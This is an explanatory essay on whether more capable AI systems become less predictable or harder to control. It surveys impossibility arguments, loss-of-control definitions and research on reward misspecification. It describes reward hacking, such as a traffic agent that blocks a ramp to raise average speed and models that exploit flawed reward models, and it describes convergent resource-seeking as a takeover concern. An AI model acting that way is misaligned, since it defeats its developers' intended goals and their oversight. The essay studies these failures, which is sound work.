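# Does greater capability make AI systems more unpredictable?

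## What capability, predictability and control mean

Some researchers think that AI systems become harder to predict as they become more capable, and that people lose control of them as a result. Others think that greater capability does not by itself make people lose control, because control depends on how people design and train a system and what they allow it to do.

The two camps often use "predict" to mean different things. Someone may not know which move a chess program will play next but be quite sure that it will win. A company may know precisely how often its software fails but not which customer a failure will affect.

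### How a language model works

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text as a string of tokens (words or parts of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Its behavior depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which no programmer sets by hand.

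*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field with guidance from over 100 experts, describes how developers arrive at a model's weights. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after wrong guesses about what comes next so that later guesses are a little better. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, developers make it a useful one by showing it examples of good answers and applying reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm strengthens the tendencies that led to high-scoring outputs. The scores may come from human ratings or from automatic checks, such as whether a sum is right or code runs.

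Developers choose the data, the score and the amount of computing power used to train a model, but they have to test the finished model to find out how it behaves. No line of code specifies how it will respond to an angry customer, for example. According to Bengio and colleagues, training is so complex that "developers cannot fully predict or control what behaviours a model will exhibit."

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

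A model's output is a set of probabilities, and something has to pick one token from it. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the usual method, a weighted random draw that a setting called temperature controls. If the model gives token *i* a raw score z_i, then at temperature T the chance of drawing that token is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at temperature T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5, and the share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. The model draws every token this way, based on the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so one unlikely word early on can change the rest of the answer.

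Even at temperature zero, where the same prompt should always give the same answer, a model's answers often vary. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a test in which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different completions. Computers store numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, a computer can return 0 for (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 but 0.1 for 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20). Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of that batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. When the engineers fixed the order, all 1,000 completions were identical.

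The amount of variation a user sees when repeating a prompt depends mostly on the temperature setting. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated prompts to two small, older models. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new output. These figures count any change of wording, so they overstate how often the substance changed. At temperature zero, the outputs shared most of their words.

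This kind of randomness comes from a setting and an engineering shortcut, and engineers can remove it. Removing it would not settle the dispute. It would make a model repeatable, meaning it gives the same answer each time, but a person who has not yet run the model still wouldn't know what that answer will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the same distinction in 2008, between the unpredictability of intelligence and the noise of a random number generator.

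### What turns a model into an agent

A model on its own only produces text. An agent is a model that acts over many steps through tools, such as a web browser or a command line. Ordinary software, which developers call scaffolding, connects the model to these tools. After the user states a goal, the model produces text that includes a command, such as one to open a file. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the result to the model's input. The model then produces the next command, and the process repeats until the task ends or someone stops it.

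In the loop, a wrong command can delete a file without a person doing anything, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat window has no effect until someone acts on it. Web pages, error messages and other people's emails also feed into the loop's next step, and the developer has seen none of them beforehand.

### Capability, power and control

*Capability* is how well a system can perform tasks. It is usually measured by success on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Test conditions sometimes fail to bring out a system's full performance, in which case the score understates its capability.

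*Power* is how much a system can change in the world, given its abilities, tools and permissions. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment" and insist on distinguishing it from capability. A model that solves olympiad mathematics in a chat window, with no tools, has great capability but little power. A crude script authorized to move a bank's money has great power despite its limited capability. Bengio and colleagues list the features of an AI system's surroundings that affect the stakes: how critical the connected systems are, what channels the AI system has to the outside, and which actions it is authorized to take.

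Capability and power are separate concepts, but a system can use its capability to gain power. If it is good enough at breaking into computers, it may obtain access that nobody granted it. Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about how often this happens and whether people can prevent it.

*Control*, in the glossary of Bengio and colleagues, is the ability to influence a system's behavior in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. It comes in several forms. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take over four of them from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Suppose a user tells an agent to clear her inbox:

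- Under explicit control the agent follows the literal order and deletes everything.
- Under implicit control it applies common sense and archives the messages.
- Under intention-based control it works from a model of what she is after, perhaps an end to the backlog, and so answers the routine messages and flags the rest.
- Under delegated control it waits for no order at all and handles her mail as it computes she would approve.

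Each step down that list makes the agent less likely to cause a disaster by taking instructions too literally, but also makes its next action harder to predict. A developer who wants a useful assistant deliberately gives up some ability to predict individual actions.

The choice of definition distorts the debate most for *loss of control*. Uuk and colleagues define it as the point at which developers can no longer "reliably predict or steer" a system's behavior. Under this definition, a system that becomes unpredictable is already out of control, which settles the question in the first camp's favor without any evidence. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves prediction out. Its definition, reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down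 a model." Bengio and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it would be extremely costly or impossible.

The most useful definition of loss of control here is the one closest to the European definition, a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop what a system does. Under this definition, whether unpredictability leads to loss of control is a question of fact.

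Control is also a matter of degree. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that runs from deviation, where the harm is small and easy to interrupt, through bounded loss of control, where the harm is severe but people can still end it, to strict loss of control, where the harm is severe and persists. They also distinguish control from alignment, which means that a system pursues the objectives its developers intend. People may keep a misaligned system under control with enough safety measures, much as a bank can employ a dishonest clerk without losing money if two people must sign for every transfer.

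### Four things one may want to predict

An observer might try to predict four different things about an agent assigned to repair a fault in a company's payroll program.

*Action prediction* means saying which step the system will take next, for instance which file it will open. Predicting every step correctly quickly becomes harder as a task gets longer. If an observer predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, and the predictions are independent, she gets all the steps right in about 36% of 20-step runs and about 8% of 50-step runs. More capable agents take on longer tasks, so greater capability can make a full run harder to predict even if each step is as predictable as before.

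*Outcome prediction* means saying what result the system will bring about, without knowing its steps. For example, an observer might predict that the payroll program will work by evening without knowing which repair the agent will find, even if there are dozens that would work.

*Failure prediction* means identifying in advance the tasks or runs in which the system will go wrong. This requires more than knowing the failure rate. If an agent succeeds on 90% of such repairs and the runs are independent, then in 95 out of 100 batches of 1,000 repairs it will complete 900, give or take about 19. The total is highly predictable, but the payroll manager needs to know which repairs will fail so that she can assign those to a human. Bengio and colleagues call current capabilities "jagged" because systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A task's difficulty for people is therefore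 a poor guide to whether a system will fail at it.

*Capability forecasting* means predicting, before developers train a model, what it will be able to do. In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues define "emergent capabilities" as those that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup.

### The chess example

Chess shows how far action prediction and outcome prediction can come apart, and it has the advantage of a formula. Tournament players have Elo ratings, numbers that rise and fall with their results. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half, is

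E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

With equal ratings, d = 0 and E = 0.50. A gap of 200 points gives 0.76. At 400 points the power of ten becomes 10^(−1), or 0.1, so E = 1/1.1 = 0.91. At 800 points it is 0.01, and E = 0.99. (An expected score of 0.91 is not quite a 91% chance of winning, because draws count. Winning 82% of the games and drawing the rest gives the same figure.)

The weaker player, rated 800 points below her opponent, can predict some of his moves, such as an obvious recapture, but not all of them. If she could, she would be able to play them herself and would not be rated 800 points lower. Yet she can be nearly certain of the result. As the rating gap grows, her forecast of the result improves, from a coin toss between equals to an expected score of 99 points in 100 for her opponent, while her forecast of the moves, if anything, gets worse.

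Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, notes that the developers of the chess program Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaZero did not know what move their program would make each turn. They could predict that it would try to win, and it won. He quotes Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes."

Skill makes an outcome predictable only to someone who knows the goal it is being used for. In the chess example, everyone knows the goal, and the game can end in only three ways. If someone has bribed the grandmaster to lose, however, the forecast from the ratings is worthless, although his strength has not changed. Outside games, the goal is often uncertain. Yampolskiy himself observes that in most real-world cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms.

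### Unpredictable but controlled, predictable but uncontrolled

Being able to predict a system is also different from being able to control it. If a sealed machine rolls a die every second and shows the number on a screen that nobody uses, no one can predict the next roll, but the machine is entirely under control, since it affects nothing and anyone can unplug it. If a truck with no brakes and a jammed steering wheel is rolling down a long straight road, an engineer could predict where it will be in ten seconds to within a few meters, but she couldn't stop it.

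These cases also show why people connect the two ideas. If the die were wired to a hospital drug pump so that each roll set a dose, its unpredictability would become dangerous. The die would be no more random than before, but its rolls would now affect patients. Prediction can't restore control of the truck, but it gives people time to clear the road. Prediction matters most when a system's actions have large effects that people can't undo. People can tolerate a good deal of unpredictability when they can watch, interrupt and reverse what a system does.

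The main argument on each side concerns a different kind of prediction. Yampolskiy's is about action prediction. He claims that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals, though he allows that people may still predict the overall outcome with some statistical certainty. Narayanan and Kapoor, in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, rely on restricted permissions, audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs, none of which requires anyone to predict the system's next step. Their argument does need outcome prediction, at least as a reliable limit on what the system can bring about, and enough failure prediction for audits to find the serious faults before they do harm. Their case is therefore weakened little by evidence that an agent's next step is hard to predict, but it would be weakened a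 great deal by evidence that nobody can tell in advance where an agent will go wrong, or that agents get past the limits people set for them.

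## The case that a system smarter than its observer cannot be predicted

The idea that nobody can predict a mind greater than their own owes much to science fiction. The novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that authors who tried to imagine future technology in detail increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future." An author who invents a character cleverer than herself can't think of the clever things that character would. Roman Yampolskiy turned this intuition into a proof about predicting actions.

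### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy defines a superintelligence as a system smarter than any person, and he argues by contradiction:

1. A superintelligence is smarter than every person.
2. Suppose that some person could accurately predict its decisions.
3. She could then make the same decisions herself.
4. Anyone who can make the same decisions as the superintelligence is as smart as it is.
5. Step 4 contradicts step 1, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

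Yampolskiy repeats the proof word for word in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), where he presents it as one of many impossibility results in AI safety. He connects it with what he calls Vinge's Principle, the idea that anyone who designs a system smarter than themselves has to approve the design without knowing exactly what the system will do.

The proof reaches a contradiction only if the person predicts every decision the system makes. Suppose a chess player foresees 38 of the 40 moves that a grandmaster makes against her, missing only a sacrifice and the quiet move that prepares it. Those two moves can be enough to make her lose. She is still the weaker player, so the proof does not rule out her 95% accuracy. Yampolskiy accepts that better-than-random prediction remains possible.

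The proof also distinguishes only between systems that are smarter than every person and systems that aren't. It doesn't compare two systems that are both below that threshold, so it can't show that next year's model will be harder to predict than this year's.

Yampolskiy has a separate, gradual claim. He proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after she sees what the system did. If P(m) is the probability she gave beforehand to each possible move m, and Q(m) is the probability she gives it afterwards, a standard formula for the surprise in bits is

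S = Σ_m Q(m) log₂(Q(m) / P(m))

Once she has seen the move, Q assigns it a probability of 1, and the formula simplifies to −log₂ P(move). Her surprise is one bit if she had given the move a 1 in 2 chance, and ten bits if she had given it a 1 in 1,024 chance.

Yampolskiy suggests, as a "simple heuristic," that surprise is proportionate to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. He doesn't derive this, and it can't be right in general. A chess program with no skill that picks at random among 37 legal moves produces log₂ 37, or about 5.2, bits of surprise each turn. A grandmaster produces only two bits if the observer can narrow his choice to four equally likely moves.

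Yampolskiy himself quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, on how systems that are less competent than people overall can still be unpredictable because they work differently from people, searching parts of a problem that people handle badly.

### The version built on world models

A longer version of the argument replaces the vague word "smarter" with concepts from reinforcement learning, and it claims to show a gradual rise in difficulty as well as an impossibility at the limit. In reinforcement learning, an agent follows a policy π, a rule that says what to do in each state s. The value of a policy is the total reward that the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state on:

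v_π(s) = E[R_(t+1) + γ v_π(S_(t+1)) | S_t = s]

Here R_(t+1) is the next reward, S_(t+1) is the next state, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The E stands for an expectation. To work it out, an agent that plans ahead needs a world model, an internal representation of how its surroundings will respond to what it does. The argument then goes as follows:

1. An agent can act well in a complex environment only if it has a good world model.
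2. More intelligent agents therefore have better world models.
3. An agent's actions depend on its world model, because the agent uses the model to compare policies.
4. To predict the actions, an observer has to capture the model.
5. Capturing the model becomes harder as the model improves, and an observer whose own model is sufficiently worse can't do it at all.

One objection is that an observer could use a simpler or faster approximation of the agent. The argument's defenders reply that training also pushes agents toward simple, fast models, and that more intelligent agents have probably been under more of this pressure, so an observer would find little left to simplify or speed up.

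The fourth step is weaker, because many different world models lead to the same action. For example, a commuter and a traffic engineer with a live map of the city may both take the ring road. The commuter can predict the engineer's route without seeing the map.

A more accurate model of the world can make an agent easier to predict. Suppose an observer knows that one route to the office takes 20 minutes and another takes 30. A poor navigation program that often misjudges travel times might pick the faster route on 70% of days, and a good one on 99%. The observer will predict the good program more accurately. She loses this advantage when the program has information she lacks, such as a report that a truck has just overturned on the faster route.

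As an agent improves, it may at first become easier to predict because its choices come closer to what a competent observer would do. Once it surpasses the observer, it becomes harder to predict. The argument that unpredictability rises gradually with capability is sound only after that point, which a system can reach in one kind of task and not in another. Deep Blue had passed it in chess in the 1990s but had no other abilities.

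### Sutskever on reasoning

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said of AI at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024, "The more it reasons, the more unpredictable it becomes" (Dastin, 2024, *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*).

According to an unofficial transcript of the talk, *Ilya在NeurIPS 2024最新演讲* ("Ilya's latest talk at NeurIPS 2024"), Sutskever said that deep learning had been very predictable until then because researchers had been copying human intuition, the kind of processing a brain does in about a tenth of a second. In the 2014 version of the talk, he had argued that a ten-layer network could do anything a person can do in a fraction of a second. People share these intuitions, so they can often guess what such a network will do. Reasoning is less predictable, he argued, citing as evidence that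 the best chess programs are unpredictable to the best human players.

Reports of the talk sometimes include a second example, move 37 by the Go program AlphaGo in a game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts found the move inscrutable, and AlphaGo later won the match. The example fits the claim, but it comes from Dastin's article, and the transcript of the talk includes only the chess programs.

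Sutskever made the point in a few sentences and gave no measurements. His chess example also assumes an observer without a chess program of her own. For other observers and other tasks, reasoning may make a system easier to predict. If a teacher asks a class to guess 17 × 24 at a glance, she will hear many different numbers, but if the pupils work it out on paper, nearly all of them will say 408. When a problem has one right answer, reasoning makes responses converge on it, and anyone who can find that answer can predict them. Reasoning makes an agent harder to predict when it leads to good answers that the observer couldn't have reached.

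Sutskever forecast systems whose next step would be harder to guess but which would go wrong less often. He described the language models of 2024 as strangely unreliable and easily confused, and Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* quotes his forecast that their successors "will not get confused." When an audience member asked whether reasoning would let models catch their own false statements, he thought it highly plausible. Only experiments can establish whether longer reasoning makes models harder to predict and less prone to error in practice.

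### Whether a predictor has to match the system

All of these arguments assume that predicting an agent requires reproducing its thinking. An observer who can't do that has several other ways to predict the agent.

A club player with a laptop can forecast the moves of a chess program far stronger than she is by running the same program on the same position. According to steps 3 and 4 of Yampolskiy's proof, that makes her as smart as the program, but the skill is in the laptop. The proof shows at most that an unaided person can't predict a superintelligence. Yampolskiy's supporting citations don't rule out prediction by running a copy, since they concern what people can know about a program without running it.

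A copy of the system can predict it well only if the copy receives the same inputs and engineers remove the random variation caused by temperature settings and server load. Both are feasible when a model answers an exam question, but hardly feasible when an agent spends a week reading live web pages and emailing strangers, because nobody can copy the web or the strangers. The copy may also be dangerous. In an essay for a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a predictor built like the AI system may need predicting just as much as the system does.

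A developer can inspect the system's internals. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that an outsider who knew a man's brain in enough detail could in principle predict whether he will choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner, but they add that this would take far more computation than the man's own decision. A developer might accept that for a few important decisions. She would also need to know what the internal states mean, and the world-model argument has some force here because a richer model gives her more to interpret.

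A person can check an answer that she couldn't have found. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes most people several minutes, while confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. The difference is much larger for numbers with hundreds of digits. She may have no idea what answer a system will give, but she can know beforehand that she will accept only a correct one. She can therefore limit the outcome without predicting the system's action, and doing so requires much less ability than the system has.

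People can't check the plans that worry Yampolskiy most. The MIRI researchers he cites call a system strongly uncontainable if it knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people wouldn't recognize in advance as successful. A tenth-century alchemist couldn't have checked a plan that relied on twentieth-century chemistry, however long he studied it. People can't test a proposal to reorganize a company or release a new microbe the way they can test a factorization, by multiplying the factors.

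Finally, she can predict a property of the behavior and leave the rest open. For example, she can predict that a chess program's next move will be legal without knowing which move it will be. Yampolskiy collects several such examples from other writers. The physicist Michael Nielsen argues that people can use the laws of physics to rule out some futures, however intelligent the machines in them are. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects that if several independent agents compete, people can use economic reasoning to predict part of what they do. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that they could predict the large-scale behavior of some cellular automata, simple grid programs whose detailed behavior seems impossible to predict without running them step by step.

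Yampolskiy doesn't treat these examples as refutations. He concludes that people can never make AI completely safe but can make it safer, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to close the last of these options. They agree that nobody needs to predict every output of a system, which would defeat the purpose of having one. What people need to know is whether the results will fall within some acceptable set. The set might contain all outcomes in which humanity survives, or all those in which the system doesn't lie to its operators. They argue that no method can establish even this with certainty:

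1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty, because the result depends on weighing reasons that it has yet to weigh.
2. A method for predicting whether a system is safe has to be simpler than the system.
3. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any method that is sufficiently simpler than itself.
4. The system could therefore apply the safety method to itself and learn the result of its deliberation in advance, which step 1 rules out.
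5. So no such method exists.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum offer no derivation of step 1 and rest it on intuition. The intuition is strong that someone can't know the full result of a deliberation in advance, but weak that she can't know any property of it. A diner at a restaurant that serves only pasta and ratatouille can't know which she will order until she has thought about it, but she can be certain that she won't be served steak, because the menu limits her whatever she thinks. Restricted permissions limit an AI agent in the same way, provided that it can't get around them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider one restriction, a design that prevents a system from applying the safety method to itself, but dismiss it as ad hoc because nobody knows how to build it.

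Their largest concession is that their argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction. Step 1 is false if "with certainty" becomes "with high probability," because a person can predict with fair confidence that he won't have ice cream for dinner, even without thinking about it. If the argument works, it rules out proving that a system is safe, but not forecasting that it is 99.9% likely to be safe.

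They doubt that such a forecast would be good enough when human survival is at stake, unless someone could also prove how far off it might be. They also cite Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 good regulator theorem, which holds that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They take this to mean that whatever controls an AI system must share its structure and so be at least roughly as complex.

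This reading is too strong. A household thermostat can hold a room near 20 degrees by measuring only the temperature, without modeling how the air moves. How detailed a regulator's model must be depends on what it has to keep within bounds. It is an open question whether "harms nobody" can be tracked with a simple model, as temperature can, or needs a detailed one, as the movement of the air does.

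### From the agent's moves to its goal

Yampolskiy borrows part of his account from two essays on outcome prediction that Eliezer Yudkowsky published in October 2008. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will arrive. He would make the same forecast if the friend lived on the other side of the city and every turn were different, because he believes that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the roads.

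Yudkowsky uses another example to distinguish skill from randomness. He imagines playing chess against the former world champion Garry Kasparov. He can't say what Kasparov will play, but he can give each legal move a probability. He then imagines a computer that draws its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. His forecasts for the two opponents are identical on every turn, so he should expect the same number of bits of surprise from each. Still, he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov. He would be pleased to see the computer play a move he thought very unlikely, because it is probably a blunder, but alarmed to see Kasparov play the same move, because Kasparov has probably seen something he missed.

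The observer therefore predicts that Kasparov will win from knowing his goal and his skill, not from forecasting his moves. Greater capability increases only the skill. If a passenger's driver to the airport is a kidnapper, his skill makes it more certain that she will miss her flight. Greater capability thus makes outcomes easier to predict when the observer is right about the goal, but makes his predictions more reliably wrong when he is mistaken about it. This argument doesn't establish how much harm follows when a goal is only slightly off.

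In the equation for v, the value v depends on the agent's world model, but the reward R does not. In chess, R is the score for the game, and a child can learn the scoring in a minute. The value v is the expected score from each position, which grandmasters spend their lives learning to estimate. The world-model argument is therefore wrong that an agent's goal also becomes harder to predict because what the agent values depends on its world model. The airport passenger needs to know where the driver wants to go, which corresponds to R, and doesn't need to know how good each turn is.

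With a trained AI system, however, the observer may not know R either. Developers choose the reward that they use in training, but the system may learn to pursue something else. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum press this point against anyone who thinks that knowing a system's goal is enough. They consider three accounts of what a goal is:

- A goal may be a summary of behavior, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them. Knowing the goal then presupposes a prediction of the behavior.
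- A goal may be something that a system learns in training. They imagine a robot that has learned to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its developers release it with access to red paint, and it starts painting the ground red, because what it learned to want was red ground.
- A goal may be something that programmers write into the system. They grant that this would solve the problem but call it a technological fantasy, since the most promising systems contain no such thing.

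They are too quick to call the first account circular. The passenger believes that her friend wants to help because he has helped her before, and she extends that pattern to a new city. This inference can fail, but it isn't circular. The robot example shows when it fails. As long as the robot has no paint, wanting to find the square and wanting red ground might produce the same behavior, and its developers could not tell which goal it had, however long they watched it in the labyrinth. They would have to think of paint before they released the robot, and test it in a situation where the two goals lead to different actions.

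If Yampolskiy is right about instrumental goals, an observer can predict some of what a system smarter than people will do without knowing its final goal. Instrumental goals are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any final goal, and he holds that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. This prediction supports the fear of losing control more than his proof does, because a system that reliably gathers resources for an unknown purpose is a threat even to someone who can foresee each of its moves.

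## The case that stronger optimization turns small errors in a goal into large ones

A forecast based on a system's goal is only as good as the forecaster's knowledge of that goal. Developers can seldom state exactly what they want, so they train systems on a proxy goal, a measurable substitute. For example, a video site's developers may want satisfied viewers, but minutes watched are much easier to measure. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it.

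The argument is that an error in a proxy goal does more damage when the system is better at pursuing that goal. A weak recommendation system raises viewing time mostly by finding videos that people like. A strong one also raises it by showing some people videos that make them angry, because they watch longest when they are angry. Developers who expected satisfied viewers are roughly right about the weak system but wrong about the strong one. The argument is therefore about predicting outcomes, and it would hold even if developers could predict every video the system recommends.

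### A theorem about incomplete goals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a version of this argument. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but the proxy she gives to a robot mentions only J of them, where J is less than L. They make these assumptions:

- The person's utility U, a number for how good a state of the world is to her, rises whenever any of the L attributes rises. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions. Both functions are continuous.
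- Resources are limited, so the robot can't raise every attribute forever.
- The proxy never changes, and the robot eventually pushes it as high as it can go.
- For every value u, the attainable states that are worth at least u to her form a compact set. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.

The theorem is that the robot will eventually push her utility to or below any given level, provided that an attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. From the state with the highest proxy score among those where her utility is above that level, the robot can still raise the score. It can lower an omitted attribute, which does not affect the score, and use the freed resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. A robot that maximizes the score will therefore not keep her utility above that level.

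Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a recommendation system that has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose, with invented starting values, that revenue and engagement begin at 1 and the other two at 7, so the proxy score is 2 and utility is 16. When the system has brought all four to 5, the proxy score is 10 and utility has risen to 20. If it continues until revenue and engagement are each at 7.07 and the others are at zero, the proxy score and utility are both 14.1. The person is now worse off than at the start, although the proxy score kept rising even as utility fell.

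The loss in this example is small because diversity and well-being can't fall below zero. Unlimited loss requires an attribute with a very low minimum value, which is plausibly true of human survival but not of the variety of a video feed.

The theorem compares earlier and later stages of one robot's work, not a weak robot with a strong one. Defenders of the world-model argument connect it to capability by saying that a more capable agent is more likely to reach the stage where utility falls, so people need to know its goal more precisely. That seems right if a weak agent gets stuck before that stage, but a weak agent that is merely slow eventually reaches it too.

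The assumption that the proxy never changes matters more. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the person can gain steadily if she regularly revises the proxy to cover what she currently cares about most, provided the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. She also gains if the robot leaves the omitted attributes as they are. The unlimited loss thus occurs when nobody corrects the system. The theorem shows why losing control of a system with a flawed goal would be so harmful, but it doesn't show that greater capability makes people lose control.

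A proxy can also go wrong by rewarding a step on the way to the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a small error of this kind is enough to cause misalignment. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent receives 100 points for reaching its goal but then needs 1,000 steps to get another chance, an average of about 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step spent at a halfway point, the agent scores highest by staying there forever. It then never reaches the goal, even though the mistaken reward is only a twentieth of the intended one.

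### How true quality rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train a language model to score well on a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. To avoid the cost of human judgments, the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimized language models against those imperfect copies, and scored the results with the gold model.

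They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities for its answers have moved from where they started. One method of optimization, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The other is reinforcement learning. The true reward R, meaning the gold model's score, followed these formulas:

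R_bon(d) = d(α − βd)

R_RL(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors eat up the gain. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.1, the best-of-n formula becomes d(1 − 0.1d). Its slope is 1 − 0.2d, which reaches zero at d = 5. If the proxy score simply equals d, the two scores develop as follows:

| Distance d | Proxy score | True reward |
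|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | −2.4 |

At d = 10 the optimization has erased all its earlier gains, but a developer who watches only the proxy sees uninterrupted progress. Doubling β to 0.2 would move the peak to d = 2.5 and halve its height.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in true quality to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if the better answers in that data tended to be longer, the model may keep giving longer answers higher scores long after extra words have stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy doesn't explain the fall, because under mild assumptions it makes true quality rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes it drop.

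The decline was predictable. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, then correctly forecast the results for up to 60,000. The coefficient β also shrank smoothly as the reward model grew, so a more capable reward model led to better outcomes.

They also found that the damage depended on how far training pushed a model and hardly at all on the model's size, which cuts against the argument more directly. They compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, or weights. The larger one started out better and gained less from optimization, but its true reward peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was almost the same. If more capable models were better at exploiting a reward model's errors, that gap should have been wider for the larger model.

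Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, however, and they say their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose. They warn that their formulas may not hold for models that can. Their result is evidence against a gradual rise in exploitation with size, but we can infer little from it about models that can work out how their graders operate.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model, and fit the reinforcement learning formula to them. In its experiments, smaller, weaker models relied more on simple features such as length, which made them easier to mislead.

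### Abrupt changes as agents improve

If performance on the intended goal changes smoothly as optimization increases, developers have a chance to stop in time. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) looked for cases where it changes abruptly. They designed nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulated environments, which covered traffic, the response to COVID, blood sugar control and an Atari game. They trained agents on each proxy and scored them on the true reward, varying the size of the neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000. In some environments they also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions or the quality of its observations.

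Under five of the nine proxies, true reward fell as the agents grew larger. In four of those cases it fell abruptly, at a size where the agent switched to a different strategy. In one traffic simulation, the agent controls cars merging onto a highway. The true reward favors short commutes, while the proxy rewards high average speed. Small agents merge their cars, which slows the other traffic a little. Above a certain size, the agent stops its cars on the ramp permanently. Average speed rises because highway traffic flows freely, but the cars on the ramp never complete their commutes.

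In most of the environments, the proxy and the true reward were strongly and positively correlated, so the proxies were plausible choices. The switch was also hard to detect. Pan and colleagues tried detectors that compare a suspect agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted one. One detector scored 89% on one task, where 50% is chance, but every detector scored below 60% on at least one other. This evidence about failure prediction favors the first camp, because a developer who had tested only the smaller agents would have had no warning.

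Some of the failures look less serious on closer inspection, because the researchers chose the true reward. In the COVID simulation, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both intensive care use and average restrictions low. It scored worse on the true reward because that reward, unlike the proxy, included the political damage from acting before the public could see a crisis. Some health ministers would have chosen the same policy. In the blood sugar task, the larger network reduced the patient's medical risk but increased spending on insulin. In the Atari game, larger networks mostly did better on both rewards.

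Each of these agents learned from a single number, so none of them learned what commuters want. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want, which might help it pursue the intended goal even when the target it is given is flawed.

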